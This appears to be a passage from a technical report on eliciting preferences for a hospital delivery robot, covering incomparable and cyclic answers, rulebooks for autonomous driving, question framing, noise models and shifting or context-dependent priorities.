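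The improvement has to be big enough to matter. With a tolerance of 5 deliveries, one more delivery makes no difference to the manager, so the interviewer should first check that the manager would take the new P4 over the old one. The test also cannot distinguish ignorance from incomparability, because a manager who doesn't know how bad a contact is will stay undecided too. The interviewer has to ask what information would help, and supply it if possible. Drago and colleagues similarly distinguish undecided answers caused by missing data or an ambiguous question from those caused by a real conflict between objectives.

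To illustrate the test, suppose deliveries and blocked minutes count 1 point each, as before, but the manager cannot decide whether to deduct 10 or 20 points for each contact.

| Points per contact | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 48 | 48.5 | 60 | 51 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 | 18.5 | 20 | −9 |

P4 scores higher than P2 in the first row and lower in the second. One extra delivery raises P4's scores to 61 and 21, which is still lower than P2 in the second row. P4 would need nine extra deliveries to score higher in both. By contrast, a manager who is sure that each contact should subtract exactly 16 points gives P2 and P4 the same score, 36, so a single extra delivery is enough to decide between them.

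### Is it rational to have no preference?

Standard utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that a person always prefers one of two options or finds them equally good. Robert Aumann challenged this assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). As Drago and colleagues summarise his argument, being unable to choose is not irrational, and forcing someone to decide when they cannot goes against their rationality. They add that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, also doubted the axiom.

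When preferences are incomplete, a set of utility functions can replace a single one, and one option is better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. The two rows of the table are such a set. P4 beats P1, P3 and P5 in both rows, and no policy beats P2 or P4 in both, so the manager's incomplete preferences still narrow the five policies to P2 and P4.

Some behavioural evidence supports Aumann's view. Drago and colleagues cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) in which people who could put off a decision chose more consistently than people who had to choose. This suggests that forced answers are less reliable, but it doesn't show whether the undecided people lacked information or faced a real conflict.

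The robot still has to do something, since even leaving it in its dock is a policy. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about self-driving cars, which sometimes face only terrible outcomes and must still choose the least terrible one. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a person with incomplete preferences may rationally pick any option that no other option beats, which here means P2 or P4. Aumann's position is therefore compatible with having to choose, provided nobody later treats the pick as a preference.

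A series of such picks can still leave the hospital worse off. Suppose it runs the improved P4, with 111 deliveries. The manager cannot rank this against P2, so switching to P2 seems acceptable. Later the manager cannot rank P2 against the original P4, so switching to the original P4 seems acceptable too. After both switches, the hospital has lost one delivery a day and gained nothing. To prevent this, it can keep a record of the options it has given up and refuse to switch to any option that is worse than one on the record.

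### A model with four answers

Drago and colleagues build incomparability into reinforcement learning. In their comparison-based reinforcement learning, an expert watches two runs and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each run has a hidden utility on each of d objectives, and δ is the list of differences between the two runs. The model turns δ into a probability for each answer, and has to meet four conditions:

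1. If the first run is far better on every objective, "first better" is the most likely answer.
2. If it is far worse on every objective, "second better" is the most likely.
3. If the runs are almost the same on every objective, "equally good" is the most likely.
4. If the first run is far better on some objectives and far worse on the others, "incomparable" is the most likely.

Their own model extends Bradley-Terry by giving each answer a score:

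- First better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- Second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ√d · std(δ) + β

Here std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when the objectives favor different options. α and β set how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive the expert is to conflict between objectives. The probability of an answer is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four answers.

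Let the first objective be safety and the second deliveries, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the first run is 3 better on safety and 3 worse on deliveries, the differences add up to 0 and their standard deviation is 3. The scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 4.24, and "incomparable" has a probability of 95%. If the first run is 3 better on both, the scores are 3, −3, 0.5 and 0, and "first better" has a probability of 88%.

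| Difference (safety, deliveries) | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| (3, 3) | 88.2% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| (3, 0) | 30.5% | 1.5% | 11.2% | 56.8% |

The last row shows a problem with γ = 1. The first run is safer and makes just as many deliveries, so it dominates the second, yet under the model most experts would call the two incomparable. This happens because the standard deviation measures how unequal the differences are, even when the second run is no better on any objective. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, γ must be below about 0.71 to rule this out. At γ = 0.5, "first better" leads in the last row by 48% to 31%, but "incomparable" drops to 70% in the first row. With three objectives, γ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61, and with four or more, no value satisfies both this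 requirement and the four conditions.

### Why the loss cannot be convex

Training minimises a loss, which for each answer is −log of the probability that the model gave to it. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, this loss is a convex function of the difference in utility, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the four conditions has a convex loss for every answer.

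The proof uses differences of the form (x, −x), where the objectives conflict. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer when x is very large in either direction, and "equally good" must be the most likely when x is 0. One would therefore expect the probability of "incomparable" to dip around 0. Its loss would then have a peak there, so it would not be convex.

The only way out is for "incomparable" to have the same probability p all along the line, because a convex curve that levels off in both directions must be flat. The rest of the proof closes this exit:

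1. In the middle, "equally good" must be more likely than p, so p is below one half.
2. At the ends, "equally good" must be less likely than p. If its probability levelled off above zero there, convexity would stop it from being higher in the middle. So it falls to zero at both ends.
3. "First better" and "second better" then share the remaining 1 − p at each end, which is more than half. Each must be less likely than p, so neither can be zero.
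4. Their losses therefore level off in both directions as well, which makes their probabilities constant too.
5. With three constant probabilities, the fourth is also constant. "Equally good" would have to be zero everywhere, including the middle, where it should be the most likely answer.

In practice, a program may stop at utilities that no small change improves but that are not the best available. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error, and part of the bound grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best utilities by solving a finite number of convex problems. Finding an efficient procedure for three objectives, as in the hospital example, is still an open problem.

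### What the answers reveal, and what discarding them loses

Even an unlimited number of answers does not fully determine the objectives. Drago and colleagues prove that, when utilities are linear in known features of a run, the answers determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the answers also determine each one, except for which is which and the absolute size of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers equally well.

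A small simulation shows the effect. An artificial expert made 5,000 comparisons of how an agent moved on a 25-square grid. With two goals, reaching a target and reaching the top row, the program recovered both fairly well. With a third goal, avoiding obstacles, it wrongly attributed part of the obstacle penalty to the other two. An engineer who set a limit on the learned "obstacle" objective would therefore be limiting a mixture of goals. The hospital can avoid this problem because it already measures its objectives and only needs to learn how they trade off.

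The usual practice is to discard undecided answers. Bianconi, in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, describes this for language models, where one reply may be more complete and another shorter, and training simply leaves out pairs that the expert finds incomparable. The four-answer model shows what this costs. Among clear preferences only, the probability that the first run wins is

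exp(s/2) / (exp(s/2) + exp(−s/2)) = σ(s), where s = δ₁ + … + δ_d.

The remaining answers follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model applied to the sum of the objectives, so they contain no information about conflict. Out of 1,000 answers about pairs with a difference of (3, −3), the program would discard about 950. About 27 clear preferences would remain, split evenly, so the program would rate the two runs as equally good. It would then predict that a tiny improvement in one run would settle the choice, when the expert would still be undecided.

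### Rules that designers leave unranked

Designers may also leave a ranking incomplete on purpose. A rulebook, which Censi and colleagues developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, is a set of rules with priorities between some of them. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, for example by the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to people. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses driving examples to illustrate the three possible relations between two rules. One may rank above the other, as avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals; they may have equal rank; or they may be unranked, like the safety of property and the safety of animals.

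Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. Suppose the hospital wants at most 2 contacts and at most 10 blocked minutes, doesn't rank these two rules against each other, and ranks deliveries below both.

| Policy | Contacts above 2 | Blocked minutes above 10 | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
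| P2 | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| P3 | 1 | 1.5 | 90 |
| P4 | 2 | 0 | 110 |
| P5 | 4 | 0 | 115 |

P2 beats P1, and P4 beats P5 because its lower contact rate matters more than five deliveries. The rulebook does not rank the remaining options, P2, P3 and P4. As before, P2 wins if contacts come first, and P4 wins if blocked minutes come first. Neither order selects P3, so a full ranking of the objectives rules out a compromise that the partial ranking left open.

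Ranking the rules equally can keep that compromise, because Censi and colleagues let designers merge equally ranked rules into a single score. If the hospital adds the squares of the first two columns, P3 wins with a score of 3.25, against 4 for both P2 and P4. Equal rank therefore permits trade-offs between the rules, while leaving them unranked only means that nobody has decided. Designers can add a priority between unranked rules, merge equally ranked ones or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any strict preference the rulebook already contained.

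Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and that manufacturers can settle the rest. For example, they leave open whether a car passing an obstacle should put staying in its lane above keeping its distance. The car passes close to the obstacle if the lane ranks first and crosses the line if distance does. Developers have to resolve all such questions before the car drives, because its planner needs a total order.

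*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) drops unranked rules, so any two rules are either ranked or equal. Its controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the least important group, then the next, until it finds a feasible path. If some rules were unranked, the controller would have no way to choose which to relax first. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) also uses total orders, while *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) and *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) allow unranked rules. A total order is easier to compute with, but it doesn't show which priorities someone chose and which an engineer filled in to make the planner run.

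### How a crowd judged the unranked cases

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook with people's judgments. Experts wrote 14 rules and their priorities without seeing the data. Sixty-five people with driving experience in North America then watched pairs of simulated videos showing a car handle the same situation in two ways, and picked the more reasonable one. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

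The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, or 7%. In most of these, the worst violations were driving too close to a vehicle on the left in one video and on the right in the other, and the experts had left those two rules unranked. In others, neither car broke any rule. On the pairs it could rank, the rulebook's ranking matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time. The median participant agreed with the crowd's overall preference 84.1% of the time.

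To rank the remaining pairs, Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree trained on the crowd's answers.

| Method | Agreement, all pairs | Pairs that split the crowd most | Pairs with the most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression (weights) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

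The rulebook did about as well as weights fitted to the data, and its priorities prevented one serious mistake. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The rulebook ranked hitting the vehicle as better, as did 29 of 34 participants, while both the weights and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better.

Strict priority also conflicted with participants' preferences. In another pair, one car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other broke a higher-ranked rule by straying slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 participants preferred the car that strayed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule that fall below a threshold learned from data, which would be a form of tolerance.

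The study is weaker evidence about incomparability, because participants had to pick one of the two videos. An even split might mean that each person was torn, or that half firmly disagreed with the other half. But in the published example of a pair that the rulebook could not rank, 11 of 14 people chose the same video. The lack of a priority in a rulebook is therefore poor evidence that people would find the choice hard, and asking them may be enough to supply the missing priority.

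Asking about every pair of rules soon becomes impractical, since 14 rules form 91 pairs and 19 form 171. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 rules into seven groups, leaving 21 pairs of groups to rank. On the same crowd data, using the five groups that the videos could test, its rulebook agreed with people 80.9% of the time. Grouping therefore saved much work without an obvious loss of accuracy.

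### Choosing when the ranking runs out

The hospital still has to run P2 or P4 tomorrow. It can ask the manager again, use a cautious default, or let someone else decide.

Asking again makes sense if the manager lacks information. A manager torn between a penalty of 10 and 20 points per contact needs to decide only whether it should be above 16, where the ranking of P2 and P4 reverses. Reading reports on how past contacts affected patients might help. If the manager already has this information, asking again only adds pressure. If the manager then picks an option just to end the interview, the program should record it as a pick between unranked options.

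The hospital could use a cautious default without asking for further answers, but someone has to choose beforehand between two rules that can select different policies. The first rule chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. P2's lowest score in the two-row table is 28 and P4's is 20, so this rule selects P2. The second limits later regret by choosing the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best policy is smallest. If the right penalty for a contact is 10 points, P2 falls 12 points short, and if it is 20, P4 falls 8 short, so this rule selects P4.

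Keeping the current robot is another common default, and it prevents the harmful series of switches. But it strongly favors whichever robot came first. P4 would need nine more deliveries a day to replace P2, while P2 would need thirteen more to replace P4. Switching the robot off is not automatically safe either, because patients would wait for their medicines and a robot that stops in the wrong place blocks the corridor.

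Handing the decision to someone else helps if that person knows more or has the authority to settle it. A ward sister may know which corridors the emergency team uses, and a safety committee can take responsibility for a priority that an engineer should not set alone. But the other person may be just as torn. Handing over also takes time, which the hospital has when it chooses a policy but not when the robot meets a trolley in a corridor, so it needs to choose the default for those moments in advance. The robot should log each use of the default so that the committee can see how often the missing priority mattered.

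## Inconsistent answers

A manager who can compare every pair can still contradict an earlier answer. Suppose the hospital manager prefers P3 to P2, P4 to P3, and P2 to P4. No utility function fits all three answers, because P4 would need a higher utility than P3, P3 than P2, and P2 than P4. Economists call preferences without such cycles transitive. These contradictions have four main causes, and the right response depends on the cause.

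| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | It usually disappears when someone asks again | Repeat the question |
| A rule that produces cycles | It comes back in the same direction every time | Change the rule |
| The form of the question | Answers agree within one form and differ between forms | Choose the form that suits the decision, or use both |
| A change of mind | Answers agree up to some date and agree again after it | Drop the old answers that no longer hold |

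Slips alone can produce cycles. A manager who has a fixed ranking of the five policies but answers wrongly one time in ten will produce about one cycle on average when comparing every pair once. Any three policies form a cycle if the manager gets only the comparison of the best and worst wrong, or gets only the other two comparisons wrong. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.1² × 0.9 = 9%, and five policies contain ten groups of three. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 2.8% and the average number of cycles to about 0.3.

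### A tolerance that produces cycles

A cycle can also come from a rule that the manager follows perfectly. Suppose the hospital ignores a difference of one contact, perhaps because its counts are not that precise, and then prefers fewer blocked minutes:

- P3 beats P2, because they differ by one contact and P3 blocks corridors for 11.5 minutes instead of 12.
- P4 beats P3, because they differ by one contact and P4 blocks corridors for 10 minutes.
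- P2 beats P4, because they differ by two contacts and P2 has fewer.

Repeating the questions will not help, and if a program keeps the winner of each comparison, its recommendation will depend on which pair it asks about first. If it starts with P2 against P3, it will recommend P4. If it starts with P3 against P4, it will recommend P2, and if it starts with P2 against P4, it will recommend P3.

The same rule can weaken a safety standard over time. If the engineers release a yearly update that adds one contact and saves one blocked minute, the hospital compares each update with the version before it and approves. After ten years the robot has ten more contacts and ten fewer blocked minutes. The hospital's rule would have rejected that trade as a single update.

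A fixed limit never produces a cycle. With a limit of 3 contacts, P4 is unacceptable whichever policy it is compared with. The hospital can rank the acceptable policies by blocked minutes (P3, P2, P1) and put the others below them. A cycle would require a policy to rank above itself, which can't happen in a single list. Saturation levels don't produce cycles either, because they clip each policy's count before any comparison.

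A slack avoids inconsistent answers only if the hospital sees the whole table. A slack of 1 contact then leaves P1 and P2, and the hospital chooses P2 because it does better on blocked minutes. But when a question offers only two policies, the slack is measured from the safer of the two, so a slack of 1 gives the same three answers as the tolerance.

LORI, the method for inferring priority orders from comparisons, has a tolerance and can therefore represent cycles. Hüyük and colleagues illustrate this with three options whose values on the first and second reward are x = (−0.6, 2), x′ = (0, 0) and x″ = (0.6, −2), with every α and ε set to 1. They state that x beats x′, x′ beats x″ and x″ beats x, each with a probability above one half, but their formula gives 0.48, 0.48 and 0.55. For the first pair, x is clearly better on the first reward with a probability of 0.17, and there is no clear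 difference on that reward with a probability of 0.43. When there is no clear difference, x wins on the second reward with a probability of 0.73, so its overall probability of beating x′ is 0.17 + 0.43 × 0.73 = 0.48.

The model leaves about 10% of comparisons between x and x′ undecided. Splitting undecided cases evenly, as the researchers did in their cancer simulation, raises the three figures to 0.53, 0.53 and 0.56, and the example then holds. Even without the split, x beats x′ more often than it loses (48% against 42%).

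### Tversky's experiments

In the first experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), students chose between gambles designed to produce cyclic preferences. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 across five gambles, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. A disc with a black sector showed each chance without giving a number, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart.

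In Tversky's experiment, eight of 18 Harvard students showed signs of cyclic preferences in a trial session and returned for five weekly sessions, in which they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose each gamble over the one with the next smaller prize 75% to 85% of the time, yet chose the gamble with the smallest prize over the one with the largest 85% of the time. Six of the eight students had at least one cycle in the choices they made most often for each pair. Almost all the cycles occurred where Tversky had predicted, whereas random mistakes would have scattered them.

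In the second experiment, students chose between college applicants. The instructions named intellectual ability as the most important quality but warned that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which may have encouraged students to use a tolerance. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students, estimated the tolerance each seemed to use, and designed new applicants around it. About 31% of the groups of three were cyclic, compared with 20% under the transitive preferences that best fitted each student's choices.

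Among 36 other students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large, and 8 when the steps in the prize were smaller. An interviewer could therefore avoid many cycles by asking only about large differences in contacts, but would then learn little about where the hospital's tolerance ends.

### Doubts about how common true cycles are

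A person's answers can form a cycle when combined, even if the person never has cyclic preferences. Suppose the manager ranks the policies P4, P3, P2 on a third of days, P3, P2, P4 on another third, and P2, P4, P3 on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but the manager prefers P4 to P3 on two-thirds of days, P3 to P2 on two-thirds, and P2 to P4 on two-thirds.

In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that researchers had often mistaken such variation for true cycles. They proposed a stricter test. If each answer comes from some transitive ranking, then for any three options

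P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

A manager who chooses P4 over P3 on 90% of days and P3 over P2 on 90% must therefore choose P4 over P2 on at least 80%. A much lower figure would be evidence of a true cycle. By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students had significantly cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected in advance, using an updated version of the gambles and two new sets. One student failed the test, on two of the three sets.

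Later Bayesian studies found more violations of this test's condition. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) summarises these studies, which found strong evidence of violations for three of Tversky's eight students and for about a quarter of the participants in four repeats of his experiment. The experiments all used gambles that Tversky had designed to produce cycles, and some selected participants who seemed prone to them, so a quarter is probably too high an estimate for ordinary decisions.

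Researchers also disagree about the cause. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any priority order with a tolerance. Tversky had described another possibility, in which people weigh every difference but give large ones more than proportional weight. For example, suppose each delivery and each blocked minute counts for 1 point, and a difference in contacts counts against a plan by 9 points times its square. P3 then beats P2 by 10 + 0.5 − 9 = 1.5 points, and P4 beats P3 by 20 + 1.5 − 9 = 12.5. But P2 beats P4, because 30 + 2 − 36 = −4. Tversky proved that with three or more objectives, comparisons of this kind are guaranteed to be transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. Ranyard and colleagues found that a model of this type fitted about a fifth of all participants significantly better than one with a tolerance did.

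In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) found that cycles can even be the most common pattern. Their lotteries were inspired by a paradox in probability, in which A usually pays more than B, B usually pays more than C, and C usually pays more than A. A manager who compares two robots by asking which would have the better week more often could produce the same kind of cycle. The hospital should therefore rule out slips and changes of mind first, but a cycle that remains after both checks may well be real.

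### When the form of the question changes the answer

A manager can give opposite answers when asked about the same trade-off in two ways. The manager may be asked to choose between P2 and P4, or to say how many deliveries P4 would need to be as good as P2, which is called matching. A matching answer of 105 implies that P4, with 110 deliveries, is better, but the manager may still pick P2 when asked to choose.

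Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared choosing with matching in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, using two road-safety programmes. One programme would leave 500 people dead a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 dead and cost $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the first. When others did the matching task, filling in a missing cost to make the programmes equally good, only about 4% gave a figure that implied a preference for the first. Tversky and colleagues favoured the explanation that the most prominent objective counts for more in choices than in matching. A contact limit inferred from choices will therefore tend to be stricter than one inferred from matching, and neither is obviously correct.

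A similar effect occurs with gambles. People often choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the second.

Questions about importance have a different flaw: they omit how much of each objective is at stake. Suppose the manager gives contacts 55% of the importance and deliveries 45%, leaving blocked minutes aside. In the full table, contacts range over 5 and deliveries over 55, so one contact counts as much as 55/45 × 55/5 = 13.4 deliveries. If the engineers show only P2, P3 and P4, the ranges shrink to 2 and 30, and the same percentages make one contact count as much as 18.3 deliveries. P4 offers 15 more deliveries than P2 for each extra contact, so the percentages favor P4 with the full table and P2 with the shorter one.

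People could change their percentages when the ranges of the objectives change, but von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that they adjust too little. It is better to ask about specific changes, such as "Is going from 4 contacts to 2 worth more than going from 80 deliveries to 110?"

The layout of a question may also affect whether answers form cycles. Tversky argued that people who see options one at a time tend to judge each as a whole, while people who see one objective at a time compare differences. Only comparing differences can produce cycles, so showing the manager one complete robot after another might prevent some of them. Regenwetter and colleagues add that forcing a choice can create false cycles. A person with no preference will pick each option about half the time, and in a small sample the majorities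 can easily form a cycle by chance. Offering "equally good" and "cannot say" as answers reduces this risk.

### Constructed and stable preferences

Some psychologists draw a stronger conclusion from these effects. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often have no ready-made preference to report and work one out when somebody asks. The wording, the layout and the options on show all affect the result. If so, a better questionnaire cannot uncover the hospital's "true" exchange rate between contacts and deliveries, because there was none before the interview. (Anchoring on a starting point fits this account as well.)

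But not every preference is so easily shaped, as the research on strong protected values showed. People also seem to answer more consistently about familiar things. In the study by Regenwetter and colleagues, one set of gambles offered prizes such as sandwiches, film rentals and paperbacks, which the students had ranked beforehand. The study's counts imply that, on average, under 3% of the groups of three in this set were cyclic, compared with 11% or 12% in the two sets with cash prizes, where the trade-offs were harder. Random answers would give 25%.

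A hospital may have a stable view that a robot should never knock over a patient, but no view on how many deliveries would make up for the robot brushing against someone's sleeve. It has to work out an answer to the second kind of question during the interview. The interviewer should supply the relevant facts, ask the question in more than one form and record which form produced each number. If choice questions give a limit of 3 contacts and matching questions give 5, the hospital has to decide between them, and averaging them to 4 would hide that decision.

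### Modelling noise and keeping contradictions

The simplest remedy is to assume that answers contain random errors, as the Gaussian-process and Bradley-Terry models do. This works well for slips. Zintgraf and colleagues let people reorder options between questions, which could reverse an earlier comparison, and kept both the old and new comparisons in the data. Removing the contradictory comparisons made no significant difference in their experiments, but those experiments measured overall utility, so they don't show how contradictory answers affect a safety limit.

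A noise model can be badly wrong about a cycle that comes from a rule. If the hospital gives the same three cyclic answers every time, P2, P3 and P4 each win one comparison and lose one. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model then gives all three the same utility and treats 4 contacts as no worse than 2. If the program started with equal weights, those weights would break the tie in favour of P4, the least strict of the three.

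Keeping old answers after the decision-maker changes their mind has a similar effect. If the hospital has tightened its limit from 4 contacts to 2, combining old and new answers gives an estimate between the two, which is too loose. If the hospital has relaxed its limit, the estimate is too strict.

Even when all the errors are slips, an estimate that is right on average is often unsafe. Suppose the model's estimate of the limit is 4 contacts, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. An agent that makes full use of this limit has a 50% chance of exceeding the true one. Setting the limit at 2.7 reduces that chance to 10%, but the agent makes fewer deliveries.

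### Showing the person the conflict

Another remedy is to show the manager the cycle and ask which answer to change. People rarely notice cycles themselves. None of the students Tversky interviewed after his second experiment realised that their choices were cyclic, and a few emphatically denied it and asked to see his records. One who saw the evidence said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the tolerance rule reasonable when Tversky explained it.

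The manager's correction sets the safety standard, because each possible change selects a different policy:

- If P4 becomes better than P2, P4 comes first, with 4 contacts.
- If P3 becomes better than P4, P3 comes first, with 3 contacts.
- If P2 becomes better than P3, P2 comes first, with 2 contacts.

This remedy can err in either direction, depending on which answer the interviewer questions. If the interviewer points out that the manager accepted both small steps and so should accept the large one, this will push the result towards 4. The interviewer should show all three corrections together, with the number of contacts each would allow.

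If the manager wants to keep some tolerance, one compromise is to use fixed bands and ignore differences within each band. Bands of 1–2 and 3–4 contacts give the ranking P2, P4, P3, while bands of 2–3 and 4–5 give P3, P2, P4. Neither ranking has a cycle, but both treat some differences of one contact as important and others as negligible. The hospital should set the band edges where it sees a real difference in harm.

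### Leaving the contradiction unresolved

If nobody can resolve the inconsistency, a program can look for a policy that does well under every remaining interpretation. Suppose the answers don't establish whether the contact limit is 2, 3 or 4, and the hospital otherwise wants as many deliveries as possible. P2 meets all three limits. If the true limit is 4, choosing P2 means 30 fewer deliveries a day than choosing P4, so requiring a policy to meet every possible limit errs towards caution.

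Minimizing the greatest regret can again select a different policy. If breaking the limit counts as a loss of 40 deliveries, P4's regret is greatest when the limit is 3. It then scores 110 − 40 = 70, which is 20 less than P3. P2's greatest regret is 30, so the rule picks P4. It picks P2 only if breaking the limit counts as a loss of more than 50 deliveries. The rule is therefore cautious only if someone has set this loss high enough, and setting a loss turns the limit back into a penalty. Both versions also fail if a slip has already eliminated the correct interpretation.

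A more radical option is to give up transitivity. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) present *REBEL*, which trains language and image models using differences in reward between pairs of outputs. They say it can be extended to intransitive preferences, which they consider common in practice, but their main experiments give each output a single score, which cannot produce cyclic preferences.

When the answers give no ranking, one game-theory definition of "best" is a random mix of policies that no single policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Under the one-contact tolerance, this mix runs P1, P2 and P3 on a third of days each. It averages 2 contacts, 17.8 blocked minutes and 76.7 deliveries. P2 alone has the same number of contacts but only 12 blocked minutes and 80 deliveries, so it is better than the mix on average. If the engineers had never trained P1, the mix would consist of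 P2, P3 and P4, and the robot would have 4 contacts on a third of days. The method uses every answer, including the ones that gradually loosen the standard.

### Detecting a change of mind

If the hospital's preferences have really changed, relying on its old answers does harm, but discarding them too readily wastes information. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of handling this in interactive evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly improves a population of candidate solutions and asks the user to rank a few. The program kept all past rankings, kept only the latest one, or discarded the old ones only when it detected a change. A simulated user ranked five solutions on each of nine occasions and changed preferences at the third.

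Discarding old answers only after a detected change gave the best final solutions, and keeping only the latest ranking gave the worst. Shavarani and colleagues suggest that a better version would keep old answers that still agree with the new ones. An older approach they describe gradually gives past answers less weight, which needs no detector but also reduces the weight of answers that still hold.

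Their detector would not help with the hospital's robot. It reports a change only when an objective the program is not currently optimising starts to matter to the user. This could happen often with the simulated users, who cared about two objectives out of as many as 20. The robot already optimises all three of its objectives, so the detector would never report a change, even if the contact limit dropped from 4 to 2.

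A simpler check is to repeat a few questions about policies near the limit at regular intervals. One reversed answer is weak evidence of a change of mind, because if the manager slips one time in ten, two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time through slips alone. If the earlier answer was well established, slips would produce three reversals in a row only once in a thousand times.

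Waiting for that much evidence is reasonable before loosening a safety limit but risky before tightening one. If the program fails to detect that the limit should be stricter, people remain exposed to the risk the old limit allowed, whereas failing to detect that it could be looser only loses deliveries. The hospital could therefore tighten the limit provisionally after a single new "unsafe" answer and loosen it only after several consistent "safe" ones. This errs towards caution, so if a mistaken answer lowered the limit from 4 contacts to 3, the hospital would lose 20 deliveries a day until somebody repeated the question.

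## Priorities that depend on the situation

Suppose the manager chooses P2 over P4 on Monday and P4 over P2 on Thursday, and repeats both answers when asked again. Both answers follow one consistent rule, but they look careless because the question omitted a variable that the rule depends on. On Monday the manager was thinking of the children's ward, where contacts come first, and on Thursday of an emergency, when clear corridors come first. With the earlier saturation levels of 2 contacts and 10 blocked minutes, the first order selects P2 and the second selects P4.

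Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a variable hidden context, which they define as anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model trained on those answers. They prove that, when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. If the questions cover all pairs equally often, this amounts to ranking the options by the average share of comparisons each one wins.

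The manager's two orders rank the policies like this:

- Children's ward: P2, P1, P3, P4, P5
- Emergency: P4, P5, P3, P2, P1

If 55% of the answers concern emergencies, P4 wins 66% of its comparisons and P2 wins 59%. The model ranks P4 first, so the robot runs it on the children's ward too. P5 is not the best policy in either situation, but if the engineers drop it from the questions, P2 wins 63% and P4 only 55%, so the recommendation switches to P2.

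Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a distribution of possible utilities for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that something is missing, but it doesn't show what. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgments about sharing out humanitarian aid, learns several sets of priorities and uses recorded features of the situation to choose between them. This works only if somebody has recorded the right features.

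### Repeating the question with the situation stated

The interviewer can test for hidden context by asking "P2 or P4?" three times about the children's ward and three times about an emergency, mixed in with other questions. Suppose the manager picks P2 all three times for the ward and P4 all three times for the emergency. A manager who has one fixed preference but contradicts it one time in ten would answer this way less than once in a thousand times, and one who answers at random would do so about once in 64.

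Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous answers to forced-choice questions cannot show what caused an even split if nobody is asked twice. The split could come from people who answer at random, from two firm camps, or from people who have no preference but must pick something. Asking the same person twice reveals the firm camps, and allowing people to abstain reveals those without a preference.

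The same calculation works for one manager if we compare situations instead of people. Suppose the manager has opposite priorities in two situations, each situation accounts for half the questions, and the manager slips one time in ten. Two answers about the same situation then differ 18% of the time, while two answers about situations drawn at random differ 50% of the time. If slips caused all the disagreement, the two rates would be equal.

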